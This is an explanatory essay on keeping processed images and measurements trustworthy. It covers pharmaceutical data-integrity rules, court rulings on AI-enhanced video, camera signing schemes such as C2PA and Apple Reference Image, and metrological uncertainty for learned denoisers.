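A company that makes medicines tests each batch, and an inspector may ask years later how it got a result. Two guides set out what the company's records should look like, MHRA's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) and FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). (MHRA is the UK's medicines regulator, and GXP stands for the "good practice" rules that cover laboratories, factories and clinical trials.) Both use the acronym ALCOA:

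- **Attributable:** the record identifies who produced the data, or which instrument did so automatically. Staff who change data therefore can't share a login.
- **Legible:** people can read the record, and it is permanent.
- **Contemporaneous:** staff record the data as they do the work. An analyst who writes a weight on a scrap of paper, copies it into the notebook later and throws the scrap away has broken this rule.
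- **Original:** the laboratory keeps the first record, or a copy that it has checked against the first.
- **Accurate:** the record is correct.

The longer form, ALCOA+, adds that data should be complete, consistent, enduring and available, though MHRA expects the same of companies whichever acronym they use. A number also needs context. In MHRA's example, the figure 3.5 is meaningless without the unit, the substance, the batch, the analyst's name and the date.

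If a learned model removes a real speck of contamination from a microscope image of an injectable drug, the file can still carry the right name and time, open without trouble and sit untouched in the archive. It fails only the last ALCOA criterion, accuracy, and record-keeping cannot reveal that failure. MHRA acknowledges more generally that controls on integrity do not necessarily guarantee the quality of the data.

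Record-keeping is much better at exposing what people do to data afterwards. Chromatography, a standard way of measuring impurities, separates a mixture and draws a graph with a peak for each substance. The area of a peak above a baseline gives the amount of that substance. Suppose an impurity is limited to 0.10% of the main ingredient, whose peak has an area of 10,000. The impurity's peak is a triangle 6 units high and 4 wide, so its area is 12, or 0.12%, and the batch fails. If the analyst raises the baseline by 1 unit, the triangle above it is 5 units high and about 3.3 wide, so its area is about 8.3, or 0.08%, and the batch passes.

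Analysts sometimes have a good reason to move a baseline, so the rules allow it but require an audit trail, a secure, automatic log of who changed what, when and why. Ordinary users should not be able to switch it off. The laboratory also has to keep every result from reprocessed data so that an inspector can see whether the analyst kept adjusting until the batch passed. FDA uses the phrase "testing into compliance" for the similar practice of testing samples until one gives the desired result.

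Generative models make this sort of selection very easy. If a sharpening model leaves out a speck in 20% of its runs, someone who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one picture without it. Only a log of all ten runs would show that the picture had been selected.

The FDA doesn't accept a printout in place of a chromatography file. A reviewer can move the baseline back in the file but not on paper. A printout may also leave out the part of the data that shows a contaminant.

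### When the instrument discards its first reading

MHRA defines raw data as the "first-capture of information", but many instruments never store their first reading. A laboratory balance turns an electrical signal into grams and prints the weight without storing the signal. Both regulators accept the printout as the original. If an instrument stores data but overwrites them when its memory is full, MHRA expects the laboratory to review them regularly and, where the equipment allows, copy them to other storage. Sometimes a company running a drug trial can't get the original data, for instance because it doesn't control the MRI scanner and the scanner's operator provides only summary statistics. The company then has to document the risks and what it has done about them.

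In practice, "original" means the earliest version that somebody stored. This is harmless for a laboratory balance, because the conversion to grams follows a fixed rule that anyone can check with a known weight. The MHRA accordingly says that simple instruments may need only calibration, while complex ones need validation for their intended purpose.

A microscope camera with learned noise reduction is a harder case. If the camera cleans up each image before saving it, the cleaned image is the first stored capture and arguably counts as the raw record, even if the cleaning removed a speck. A laboratory can check a balance with a known weight, but no single test object can check how a camera handles specks. MHRA's other requirements are more useful here. A laboratory must understand the limitations of its equipment, justify how much detail it collects, and keep raw data that allow someone to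 reconstruct the whole activity. A laboratory that took these requirements seriously would set the camera to save the frames before noise reduction, or buy one that could.

### The EU's draft rules on AI in medicines manufacturing

*Annex 22* is a draft addition to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectors, published it for comment in July 2025. It covers learned models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

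The draft allows only static models, which stop learning before use, and requires them to always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", but a factory could use them for non-critical work if qualified staff were responsible for checking the output.

A factory that wants to use a permitted model would have to describe the inputs it expects, including rare ones, before testing starts. To pass, the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a factory that has never measured how many cracked vials its human inspectors miss would have to do that first. The people who build the model must not have seen the test data. After approval, the factory has to assess whether any change to the model, the system around it or the objects it examines requires a new test.

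These are sensible requirements for learned image processing, but the argument for excluding generative AI is weaker than it looks. The draft bases the exclusion on the demand for identical outputs. A diffusion model would meet that demand if its operator fixed the random choices in advance, and it would still invent just as much detail. A network that turns the toy sensor's reading of 10 into (9,1) every time is also consistent, but it is wrong whenever the scene is (1,9). A better reason to keep generative models away from critical work is that their mistakes look like real findings.

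Human reviewers can also miss errors that become clear only across many cases. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's model for rating the seriousness of manufacturing incidents. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it rated every incident medium or low, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the person who approved it, and the client noticed the problem only when it compared a few months of ratings by site. A reviewer who approves denoised images one at a time would have the same difficulty seeing what a network routinely removes.

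The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said in February 2026 that it expected a final text by the end of the year. The text was still a draft on 4 November. The final version may drop the exclusion of generative AI. EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* reports that the consultation suggested support for allowing its use. For the workshop, held in the summer of 2026, EMA asked experts whether safeguards can reliably catch hallucinations, and whether there are critical decisions for which no safeguard would be enough.

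### Images in scientific journals

In the early 2000s the *Journal of Cell Biology* adopted a rule on image editing that many other scientific journals have since followed in some form. Authors may adjust the brightness, contrast or colour of a whole image if this doesn't hide anything in the original, but they may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce a specific feature. *Nature* also asks authors to keep their unprocessed files, which its editors may request, and to name the software they used.

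Learned noise reduction fits this rule badly. Even when an author applies it to the whole image, the network may strengthen one faint spot and erase another of the same brightness, depending on what surrounds each. A brightness adjustment can't do that, because it changes pixels of equal brightness by the same amount. If editors judge the processing by its effect rather than by how the author applied it, it can break the ban on altering specific features without the author choosing any. The author might not even know, so the journal has good reason to ask for the unprocessed file.

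### Newsrooms and the Minneapolis still

The Associated Press, one of the largest news agencies, prohibits its journalists from altering the elements of a photograph. Its 2023 guidance on generative AI also prohibits them from using such tools to add or remove elements.

World Press Photo, which runs a leading photojournalism contest, needed specific rules because photographers use many kinds of software. Its 2025 contest rules allowed AI tools such as noise reduction if they added no new information and removed none that the camera had captured. The rules banned Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI, which enlarge and sharpen pictures with models that fill in detail.

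The ban on sharpening tools is easy to justify, but the permission for noise reduction is harder to apply than it sounds, because nobody can tell from the finished picture whether the software has erased faint texture. The contest therefore needs its other safeguard, which is asking photographers in the late rounds for their original camera files.

Rules like these bind only people who work for an agency or enter a contest. In January 2026 federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. The genuine video was blurry at the crucial moment, and a sharpened still from it circulated online. According to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026), people, including a former television news presenter, shared it thousands of times.

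The general shapes in the picture matched the video, but the kneeling agent had no head and no visible hands. A leg had merged with a gun on the ground, and the bottom of a man's boot had turned into something like a jagged rock. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed that the picture was an AI-enhanced version of a real frame.

The errors affected the details that mattered as evidence. US officials disagreed about whether Pretti had been brandishing a gun or no longer had one when agents shot him, so viewers were looking for hands and weapons. Those are small, blurred and partly hidden in the video, so the model generated them mostly from its prior. A better model would probably have drawn the agent with a head and hands, but the position of the hands would have been just as much a guess. Full Fact could expose the errors because the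 original video was still online and anyone could compare the two.

### How courts test a method

US courts have two main tests for expert evidence. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), anyone who offers evidence from a novel technique has to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. Federal courts and most states instead follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), under which the judge can consider general acceptance along with whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other experts have reviewed it and what standards govern its use.

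Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on enough facts or data, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. Judges can also exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead a jury than to inform it.

Washington State still uses the *Frye* test, and one of its trial courts applied it to AI-enhanced video in *State v. Puloka* (2024), a triple-murder case. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, describes the ruling. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of blurry video of the shooting on an iPhone. The defence hired a filmmaker to improve it with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program. On cross-examination, the filmmaker could not say how the program worked, what videos its developers had trained it on, or whether it used generative AI.

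The prosecution's forensic video analyst testified that the program had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold, adding information that was not in the original and removing some that was. The judge excluded the enhanced video for several reasons:

- The technique was novel, so it had to pass the *Frye* test. The relevant community was forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and they had neither reviewed the program nor accepted it, and could not reproduce its results.
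- The video did not meet Washington's own version of Rule 702, because the process was not a transparent and validated way to show what the camera had captured.
- The enhanced video, in the judge's words, "uses opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Any value it had as evidence was far smaller than the risk of confusing the jury and starting a "trial within a trial" about the software.

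The jury saw the original video and convicted the defendant, who was sentenced to life without parole. No appeals court has reversed the ruling on the video, and Resch found no published US decision that approved generative enhancement as trial evidence. But the ruling is one trial court's decision on the evidence before it, so other judges don't have to follow it.

The judge's conclusion seems right, but the pixel count was the weakest argument for it. When a picture is enlarged sixteenfold, any method must calculate at least 15 of every 16 pixels. The simplest method copies each recorded pixel sixteen times without adding detail. The important question is whether the new pixels depend only on the recorded ones or also on other people's videos, and the defence expert could not answer questions about that.

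Courts generally accept a duplicate in place of an original, but federal rules define a duplicate as something that "accurately reproduces the original". Resch concludes that brightening a video usually meets that definition but a generative enhancement doesn't, so the lawyer who offers an enhancement should have to defend it as expert evidence. Resch also tells lawyers to demand the software version, the settings and any other attempts at the enhancement, much as an FDA inspector would.

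### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, but a party might offer an AI system's output without one. A police officer could run a face-matching program and show the jury the result without knowing how the program works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel that drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply Rule 702's conditions to machine output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it.

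The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters wanted to wait and see how AI developed, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that the problem was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Many thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad, although the published version exempted "simple scientific instruments", according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026).

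In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. Its new draft covers only "artificial intelligence", ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and requires the party offering the evidence to give notice. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* reports that a symposium on whether the rule was needed at all was due in October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version would need more than three years to take effect. That estimate may be optimistic, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

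Rule 707 would probably do little about learned processing inside cameras. The redrafted definition of AI covers systems that make predictions, which could include a network that predicts pixel values, but the rule applies only to output that would be expert testimony if a witness gave it. A face match is an opinion, whereas a photograph looks like a plain record of the scene, even if a generative zoom drew the number plate in it. Lawyers would have to realise what the camera had done before they could argue that the picture contained a prediction.

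### One rule for all three

Laboratories, newsrooms and courts could share a short rule:

1. Keep the earliest version that the equipment can store.
2. Document each later step, including the software version, the settings and any attempts that nobody used.
3. Make the result repeatable, so that someone else can start from the kept version and arrive at the same result.

The rule would have exposed the Minneapolis still at once, because whoever posted it would have had to post the blurry frame too. It would have helped less in *Puloka*. Even if the defence expert had recorded every setting, and another analyst had followed his notes and got an identical video, the work would have met all three requirements and the jury would still have seen detail that the phone never recorded. The rule makes it possible to check a result, but someone then has to check it against scenes where the answer is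 known, as *Daubert*'s question about error rates and Annex 22's pass marks both require.

Generative models also make "the same result" ambiguous. Suppose ten runs on a blurred number plate give a B seven times and an 8 three times. An expert who fixes the random choices will get the same character every time, so the method will look more dependable than it is. A better requirement would be that the answer stays the same when the random choices change. Even then, ten matching answers may only mean that the model's training data contained more Bs than 8s.

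Hospitals would need only a modest amount of storage to keep the original readings from accelerated MRI scans. For example, a scanner with 16 coils might take a series of 30 slices, with each coil collecting a quarter of a 320 by 320 grid of samples per slice. At 8 bytes per sample, the readings fill about 98 megabytes, compared with 6 for the finished images, so a hospital that made 100,000 such series a year would need about 10 terabytes. Preserving the software is harder. If the manufacturer updates the network that reconstructs the images, the hospital can no longer repeat last year's reconstruction, so the manufacturer would have to archive every version.

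A hearing aid manufacturer can apply the rule only to its tests, by keeping the test recordings, the software version and the results. The device normally stores none of the sound it processes, and recording all of its wearer's conversations would seriously invade other people's privacy.

### If the original is unreadable or was never stored

People keep original records mainly so that they can process them again in a different way. That use answers the main objection to requiring originals, which is that a radiologist can't read an MRI scanner's samples and a jury can't make sense of raw sensor values. If a radiologist doubts a lesion in a learned reconstruction, a colleague can rebuild the image from the same samples with an older method. A lesion that appears in only one version needs to be checked again, perhaps with another scan.

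Sometimes the plain version is readable but too blurred to answer the question, like the frame from Minneapolis. It is still worth keeping, because a sharpened version would hide that the camera made no usable record of the detail.

A more serious objection is that the original was never stored. No record is completely unprocessed, since even turning a sensor cell's electrical charge into a number involves rounding, so someone always has to decide which version counts as the original. A reasonable criterion is to choose a point where all the earlier steps are simple enough to check against known objects. A burst of frames merged by a fixed rule could qualify, but the output of a generative zoom could not. If a device saves only its finished output, people can still keep that output and state that it was processed.

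Courts don't yet make this distinction. The "original" in *Puloka* was an iPhone video that the phone had processed and compressed before saving. That probably did no harm in this case. But if a phone maker built a sharpening network like Topaz's into its camera, the first file the phone saved would contain the invented detail. A court might accept that file as the original recording, even if it had rejected the same network's output when an expert ran it on a computer.

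## What a signed image proves

People who treat a phone's first saved file as the original need to know that it hasn't changed. A cryptographic signature can show this, and camera makers have begun to build signatures into their products. But a signature can't show whether the picture is accurate, because a phone can sign invented detail as easily as real detail.

Integrity means that a file has not changed since a stated moment, such as when it was signed. Provenance is the file's documented origin and history, including which camera took the picture and which software edited it. Neither guarantees fidelity to the scene. Suppose a phone's generative zoom turns a blurred B on a number plate into a crisp 8, and the phone then signs the picture. If nobody changes the file afterwards and the record names the right phone and time, the picture has integrity and accurate provenance but shows the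 wrong plate number. An unsigned picture may still show every plate correctly.

### How Content Credentials work

Most signed photographs follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose leading members include Google. Camera makers such as Leica, Sony and Nikon use it. The standard's signed records, called Content Credentials, rely on hashes and digital signatures.

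A hash is a short number that software computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 256 bits, and changing one pixel changes about half of them. The camera signs the hash with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In RSA, a widely used method, the keys are numbers. A toy version could use 33 as the modulus, 7 as the private key and 3 as the public key. If the hash is 9, the camera calculates 9⁷ and divides by 33, and the remainder, 15, is the signature. To check it, a viewer calculates 15³, which is 3,375, and divides by 33. The remainder is 9, which matches the hash. If someone has edited the picture and its hash is now 8, the check fails. A forger could work out the private key here because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11, but nobody can do that on today's computers with a modulus of more than 900 digits.

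For a photograph, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The camera writes a set of statements, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls assertions. They include details of the camera, a thumbnail and a hash of the picture.
2. At least one assertion has to record an action, such as creating the picture or opening an existing one for editing. If the action creates content, C2PA also requires a label for the type of source.
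3. The camera lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each, and signs the claim.
4. It adds a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches for the signing key, and embeds the whole package (the manifest) in the JPEG.
5. The viewer's software recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and checks that it trusts the authority and that the certificate is still valid.

An editing program can add a manifest of its own and keep the earlier one, which builds up a history.

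The source-type labels come from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. One label covers ordinary digital captures, another, computational capture, covers pictures that a device has automatically merged from several frames, and others cover pictures made wholly or partly by generative AI. These labels describe how a maker classifies its process, and no one checks the picture against the scene. A phone could truthfully label a picture a computational capture even if its learned noise reduction had removed a crack in a wall.

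Credentials are also easy to lose, for example by taking a screenshot, so a missing credential is weak evidence of anything. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on AI-made pictures assume that unlabelled pictures are real. Google's answer is to sort media by whether it comes with verifiable proof of how it was made, instead of into AI and not AI. That seems sensible for provenance, but a viewer who wants to read a number plate still has to know how the recorded process affects letters.

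### The Pixel 10

A signature's reliability depends on how well the signing key is protected. C2PA's Conformance Program gives each product an assurance level that rates its security, not its image quality. Google's camera app on the Pixel 10 reached Level 2, the highest level the program had defined by September 2025.

The phone creates each signing key inside its separate security chip. Before Google issues a certificate, its servers check that the phone is genuine, that it started up with a certified version of Android, and that the request comes from a trusted app. They also check how recently the owner installed security updates, but not who the owner is. Each key signs only one picture, so nobody can link two pictures by comparing keys.

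The phone also keeps a protected clock that the user can't set, so it can time-stamp a photograph without a connection as long as it stays switched on. The time-stamp shows that the phone signed the photograph before the signing certificate expired.

Pixel phones attach credentials to every JPEG from the camera app, with a description that depends on the capture mode. Google Photos adds to the record when someone edits a picture. These credentials show that a particular kind of phone produced the file, but only if the phone's software is sound. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system.

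### The Nikon failure

In August 2025 Nikon (2025) released firmware that added the Nikon Authenticity Service to its Z6III camera. Within days Adam Horshack, who owned one, found a way around it. The camera's multiple exposure mode blends several shots into one picture, and the camera would sign the result even if one of the source pictures was unsigned. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), the company suspended the service on 5 September.

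PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format, and grafted the data onto a file from a second Z6III that had no C2PA support. He used the multiple exposure mode to get the C2PA-enabled camera to sign the result. The signed image passed validation, though it was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen.

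The hash matched the file, the signature came from a real key, and the certificate was genuine, but the camera had signed a false statement about where the pixels came from.

The damage was also hard to repair. The suspension stopped more owners from installing certificates, but those already installed kept working. Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But revocation only works if the verification software checks for it, and heise online's *Photo news* column notes that other verification sites continued to accept the falsified pictures.

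### Apple Reference Image

In September 2026 Apple introduced a system that signs the picture much earlier. Under a requirement Apple calls semantic authenticity, a reference image must faithfully show what the sensor captured, and every transformation from the raw pixels to the viewable picture "must be publicly verifiable". Apple also required that the system survive a compromised phone, and that outsiders be unable to tell whether two pictures came from the same phone.

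Apple's engineers rejected two obvious options and split the job of producing a signed picture into capture and development. Signing raw sensor values protects them, but people can't view raw values as a picture. Signing at the end of the pipeline gives a viewable picture, but an attacker can feed false data into the link between the sensor and the processor, or take over the operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it.

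In the phone's optional Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state in which its own firmware can't alter the pixels, and it signs them straight after the exposure. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its key when it first starts up on the factory line and never releases the private half. Apple certifies the public half. The Secure Enclave, a protected part of the phone's main chip, signs the few facts that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of any digital zoom. Factory records link the sensor's key to the Secure Enclave's key, so Apple can later check that both signatures came from the same phone.

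The time comes from Apple's servers, not from the phone's clock. The phone fetches a time-stamp token every 15 minutes on average, and the sensor signs the latest one along with the pixels. No one can have a token before Apple issues it, so the picture must have been taken after the token was issued. The phone requests another time-stamp after the shot, which sets the latest possible time. If the last token arrived at 14:00 and the second time-stamp at 14:11, the photograph was taken in those 11 minutes. If a photographer spends two days without a signal, the window could be two days wide. If Apple can't verify the earlier limit, it uses 31 March 2026, because the feature did not exist before then.

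The result is what Apple calls a secure digital negative. It can stay on the phone indefinitely, next to the ordinary photo.

Development happens on Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that its own staff can't see the data on them. If the owner chooses to develop a negative, the servers check the signatures and the pairing of the parts. They then demosaic the picture, adjust its tones, compress it to a JPEG and sign it. Apple says outside experts can examine the software, and it records each version in a public log designed to expose tampering. The signature combines RSA with ML-DSA-87, a newer method meant to resist quantum computers, which could in principle factor a large RSA modulus.

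Apple can revoke a single picture or every picture from one sensor. The servers use a neural network to score how well each negative matches the physical behaviour of Apple's sensors, and a run of low scores may lead Apple to revoke all the pictures from that camera. To do this, Apple has to keep a private record of which sensor took which picture. Phones check pictures against revocation lists stored on the device, so Apple doesn't learn what anyone is looking at.

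Because its code is public, this is the first of these systems to address processing as well as tampering, but the benefit depends on what the code contains. An expert can work out from a fixed demosaicing formula what it will do to a striped shirt. If Apple used a learned network for that step, an expert couldn't tell from its parameters which details it would invent, so someone would have to test it on known scenes. Gregory describes the processing as the minimum needed to make the picture viewable. That is reassuring, though such light processing may also make a reference image look duller than the normal photo.

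After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner restores it. The signed JPEG remains, but nobody can then develop the sensor data again with a different method.

### Signing first or signing last

| | Pixel 10 | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone signs | The finished JPEG | The sensor's pixel values, before processing |
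| What a viewer has to trust | The camera app and the operating system | The sensor, the Secure Enclave and Apple's servers |
| Time | A protected clock in the phone | A window between two server time-stamps |
| Final signature | A new key for every picture | Apple's own, the same for all pictures |
| When it applies | Every JPEG from the camera app | Only in Reference mode, on the main camera |

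Horshack's attack would probably have failed against Apple's design, because the pug image had never passed through a sensor and would have had no sensor signature. What happened with Nikon also fits Apple's argument that a viewer can't detect a failure earlier in the chain.

Apple's privacy complaint is weaker. The company says C2PA can tie a picture to a public identity, which could endanger someone photographing a war. The standard does allow this, but the Pixel 10 implements C2PA without naming anyone or reusing keys.

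One advantage of signing last is that the signature covers the picture people actually share. If the Pixel's generative zoom redraws a sign, the credentials can record that on the redrawn picture. Apple's Reference Image signature doesn't cover the ordinary photo, so the viewer has to compare the photo with the reference. For anyone worried about invented detail, though, that comparison is more useful than a label that might disclose AI editing, because the reference would show whether the letters were legible before the edit.

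### Criticisms of Apple's design

The sensor signs whatever light reaches it, including light from a monitor. Someone could display a generated picture on a good screen, photograph it in Reference mode and get a valid reference image. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) lists this among the main objections from software developers. Apple's fraud check may not catch this, because it looks for data that a real sensor wouldn't produce, and this data comes from a real sensor. Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't mention a check for photographed screens, though specialist capture apps have had one for some time. He works with WITNESS, a human rights group that has built such apps, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He still considers Apple's method the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts reality.

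Apple controls every stage. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026), an approving post by a well-known security expert, drew more critical comments from readers. One observed that Apple, rather than a photographer or institution, will now vouch for a picture after its owner uploads it. Another worried that someone could declare a journalist's phone compromised and so invalidate all the evidence on it. Apple's protections stop Apple from seeing the pictures and stop outsiders from linking them, but they don't really address this second worry, because Apple still decides when a sensor is compromised. Publishing a reason for each revocation, or having an outside body review it, would help.

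Schneier's post also says the system can show that several pictures came from the same iPhone. A reader pointed out that Apple promises the opposite in its paper, but that promise covers only developed pictures. Another reader quoted Apple's warning that an undeveloped negative may include the phone's serial number, and the full frame even if the photographer had zoomed in. A source who mistakenly sends a newspaper the negative could therefore identify herself.

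The mode is also off by default, because using it restarts the sensor and skips the processing that makes phone pictures attractive. Photographers on assignment may turn it on, but a bystander who sees a shooting will probably use the camera as it is. Most genuine pictures will therefore have no reference image, and people shouldn't treat the lack of one as a sign of fakery.

Few people could use the feature at first. It works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, not the telephoto lens. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that the feature would not be available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, and that owners in the EU could develop and view reference images but not take them. The Next Web's *Apple’s iPhone 18 Pro has variable aperture, and no Siri AI* adds that the Pro starts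 at $1,199.

Apple's format is also separate from C2PA, the one other camera makers share. A reader of Schneier's blog argued that Apple could have done all of this within C2PA. That may be right, because a C2PA manifest could presumably carry a sensor's signature as one more assertion. Apple says no existing commercial system met its requirements, which explains why it built new hardware but not why it needed a new format. Viewing a reference image requires a device running Apple's 2026 operating systems, though Apple lets other companies' apps on those systems display the images.

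### What the law asks of cameras

The EU's AI Act covers cameras only if they contain an AI system. Under Article 50, companies that provide systems for generating synthetic images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificially generated or manipulated. This doesn't apply if the system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or if it doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning.

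Ordinary demosaicing and noise reduction should fall under that exception. A zoom that turns a smear into legible words should not, because it changes what the picture means. But the same network can sharpen a sign correctly at noon and invent its text at dusk, and the manufacturer can't tell which has happened in a given picture. Marking everything the network has processed would be safe, but if every phone maker did that, nearly all photographs would carry an AI mark and the mark would stop being useful.

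Article 50 also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did. The definition of a deepfake covers manipulated pictures of real people, places or events that would falsely appear authentic, which could include a sharpened still with a misplaced hand. The requirement doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, so it would bind a newspaper but probably not someone who posted the still for friends.

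The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marking, so a product's deadline may depend on when it first went on sale.

A voluntary code of practice is meant to explain how to do the marking, and the Commission aimed to finish it around mid-2026. In comments on the draft in January 2026, WITNESS (2026) supported asking AI providers to build in visible marks, since people are more likely to understand marks from a few large companies than from many small ones. It also warned that C2PA's Conformance Program creates a gated system that smaller organisations may find hard to enter. That warning complicates the complaint about Apple, because the shared standard also has a gatekeeper.

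California's AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, sets rules for phones, cameras and voice recorders that a manufacturer first produces for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. These devices must offer to embed a hidden record in each file with the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date, and they must do so by default. This requirement applies only where it is technically feasible and fits widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. From January 2027, the law also bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping such records, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of Content Credentials.

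An optional mode like Reference Image would not by itself meet the California rule's default requirement. Apple could comply with ordinary metadata, though C2PA's standard looks like a more natural fit. The rule is about provenance, and the record it requires doesn't include what the processing did. A voice recorder that changed "can't" to "can" would comply if it correctly embedded its maker, its version and the time.

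## Writing and auditing a fidelity requirement

A provenance record can show who made a recording and when, but not how much error is allowed in it. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long set such limits for scales, meters and thermometers. Its terms are also useful for learned processing, although several are harder to apply there.

### Trueness, precision and calibration

The VIM, the standard international vocabulary of metrology (JCGM, 2012), defines a measurand as the quantity that someone intends to measure. A measurand has to be specific. For example, a steel rod is slightly longer at 23°C than at 20°C, so if the measurand is its length at 20°C, anyone measuring in a warmer room has to correct the result. "The size of the tumour" is too vague because it could mean the longest diameter or the volume.

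Trueness is how close the average of endlessly repeated measurements would come to a reference value. Precision is how closely the repeats agree. A scanner that gives 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1 mm for a 10 mm ball is precise but not true. A systematic error stays the same or changes predictably across repeats, and bias is an estimate of that error.

Noise reduction improves precision, and a learned model may do so at the cost of trueness. Suppose that lesions in the training scans are on average 20 units brighter than the surrounding tissue and typically vary by 3 units, while noise typically shifts a reading by 4 units. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then

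output = 20 + 0.36 × (reading − 20)

where 0.36 is 3² / (3² + 4²). For a lesion that is really 30 units brighter, the output averages 23.6, which is 6.4 too low. Repeated scans of that lesion typically vary by only 1.4 units, so someone who judged the denoiser by how well repeat scans agree would badly underestimate its error.

The same denoiser has no bias for a lesion of 20 units, so its bias depends on the input. The bias also depends on the training data. If the training lesions had averaged 25 units, the output for the 30-unit lesion would have averaged 26.8 units.

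Calibration can remove a bias from an ordinary instrument. A technician compares its readings with known standards under specified conditions, then corrects later readings accordingly. Reversing the formula above would turn 23.6 back into 30, but it would also increase the variation to its original 4 units, undoing the gain in precision. A real network is harder to correct because its response to a lesion can depend on the surrounding tissue. Two lesions of different brightness may come out equally bright, so no single correction would be right for both.

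A software update can make a calibration wrong. If version 1 shows a 10 mm ball as 12 mm, the hospital subtracts 2 mm from its measurements. If version 2 shows the same ball as 10.1 mm, subtracting 2 mm gives 8.1 mm.

A measurement result is metrologically traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, such as the definition of the metre. Each calibration adds some uncertainty. A signed photograph has a documented history but no chain of calibrations. JCGM notes that even a traceable result can contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose.

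Kachelrieß warns in *Detecting and Avoiding Pitfalls in AI-Based Image Reconstruction Formation* that Canon's PIQE software might change a patient's calcium score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease. PIQE was trained on scans from a sharper CT machine and makes ordinary scans look sharper. Each calcium deposit's score is its area multiplied by a weight from 1 to 4, which rises from 3 to 4 when the deposit's peak brightness reaches 400 units. A deposit of 10 mm² with a peak of 380 scores 30. If sharpening shrinks it to 9 mm² and raises the peak to 420, it scores 36. The patient's arteries are the same, but a doctor would be comparing the new score with risk tables compiled from unsharpened scans.

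### Uncertainty for a size and for a yes or no

JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (GUM, 2023) describes measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring. To combine independent sources of uncertainty, an analyst squares them, adds them and takes the square root. If the scanner contributes 0.3 mm to the uncertainty of a tumour's diameter and the reader's placement of the markers contributes 0.4 mm, the total is 0.5 mm. If a denoiser contributes another 1.2 mm, the total becomes 1.3 mm. Doubling that figure gives a range of about ±2.6 mm, which should contain the true diameter about 95% of the time.

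*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024) states that a result without an uncertainty is incomplete, and that uncertainty about the model itself is often larger for learned models than for models based on physics. JCGM also warns that leaving out a meaningful source of uncertainty can break a traceability chain. A hospital that reported 0.5 mm in the example above would be leaving out such a source.

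Estimating the denoiser's share is difficult. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, list five sources of uncertainty in a learned model's output. For a denoiser they would be:

- errors in the training scans
- several possible scenes fitting the same reading
- the choice of network
- the values its parameters settled on in training
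- noise in the new scan

Scanning a patient twice reveals only the last of these.

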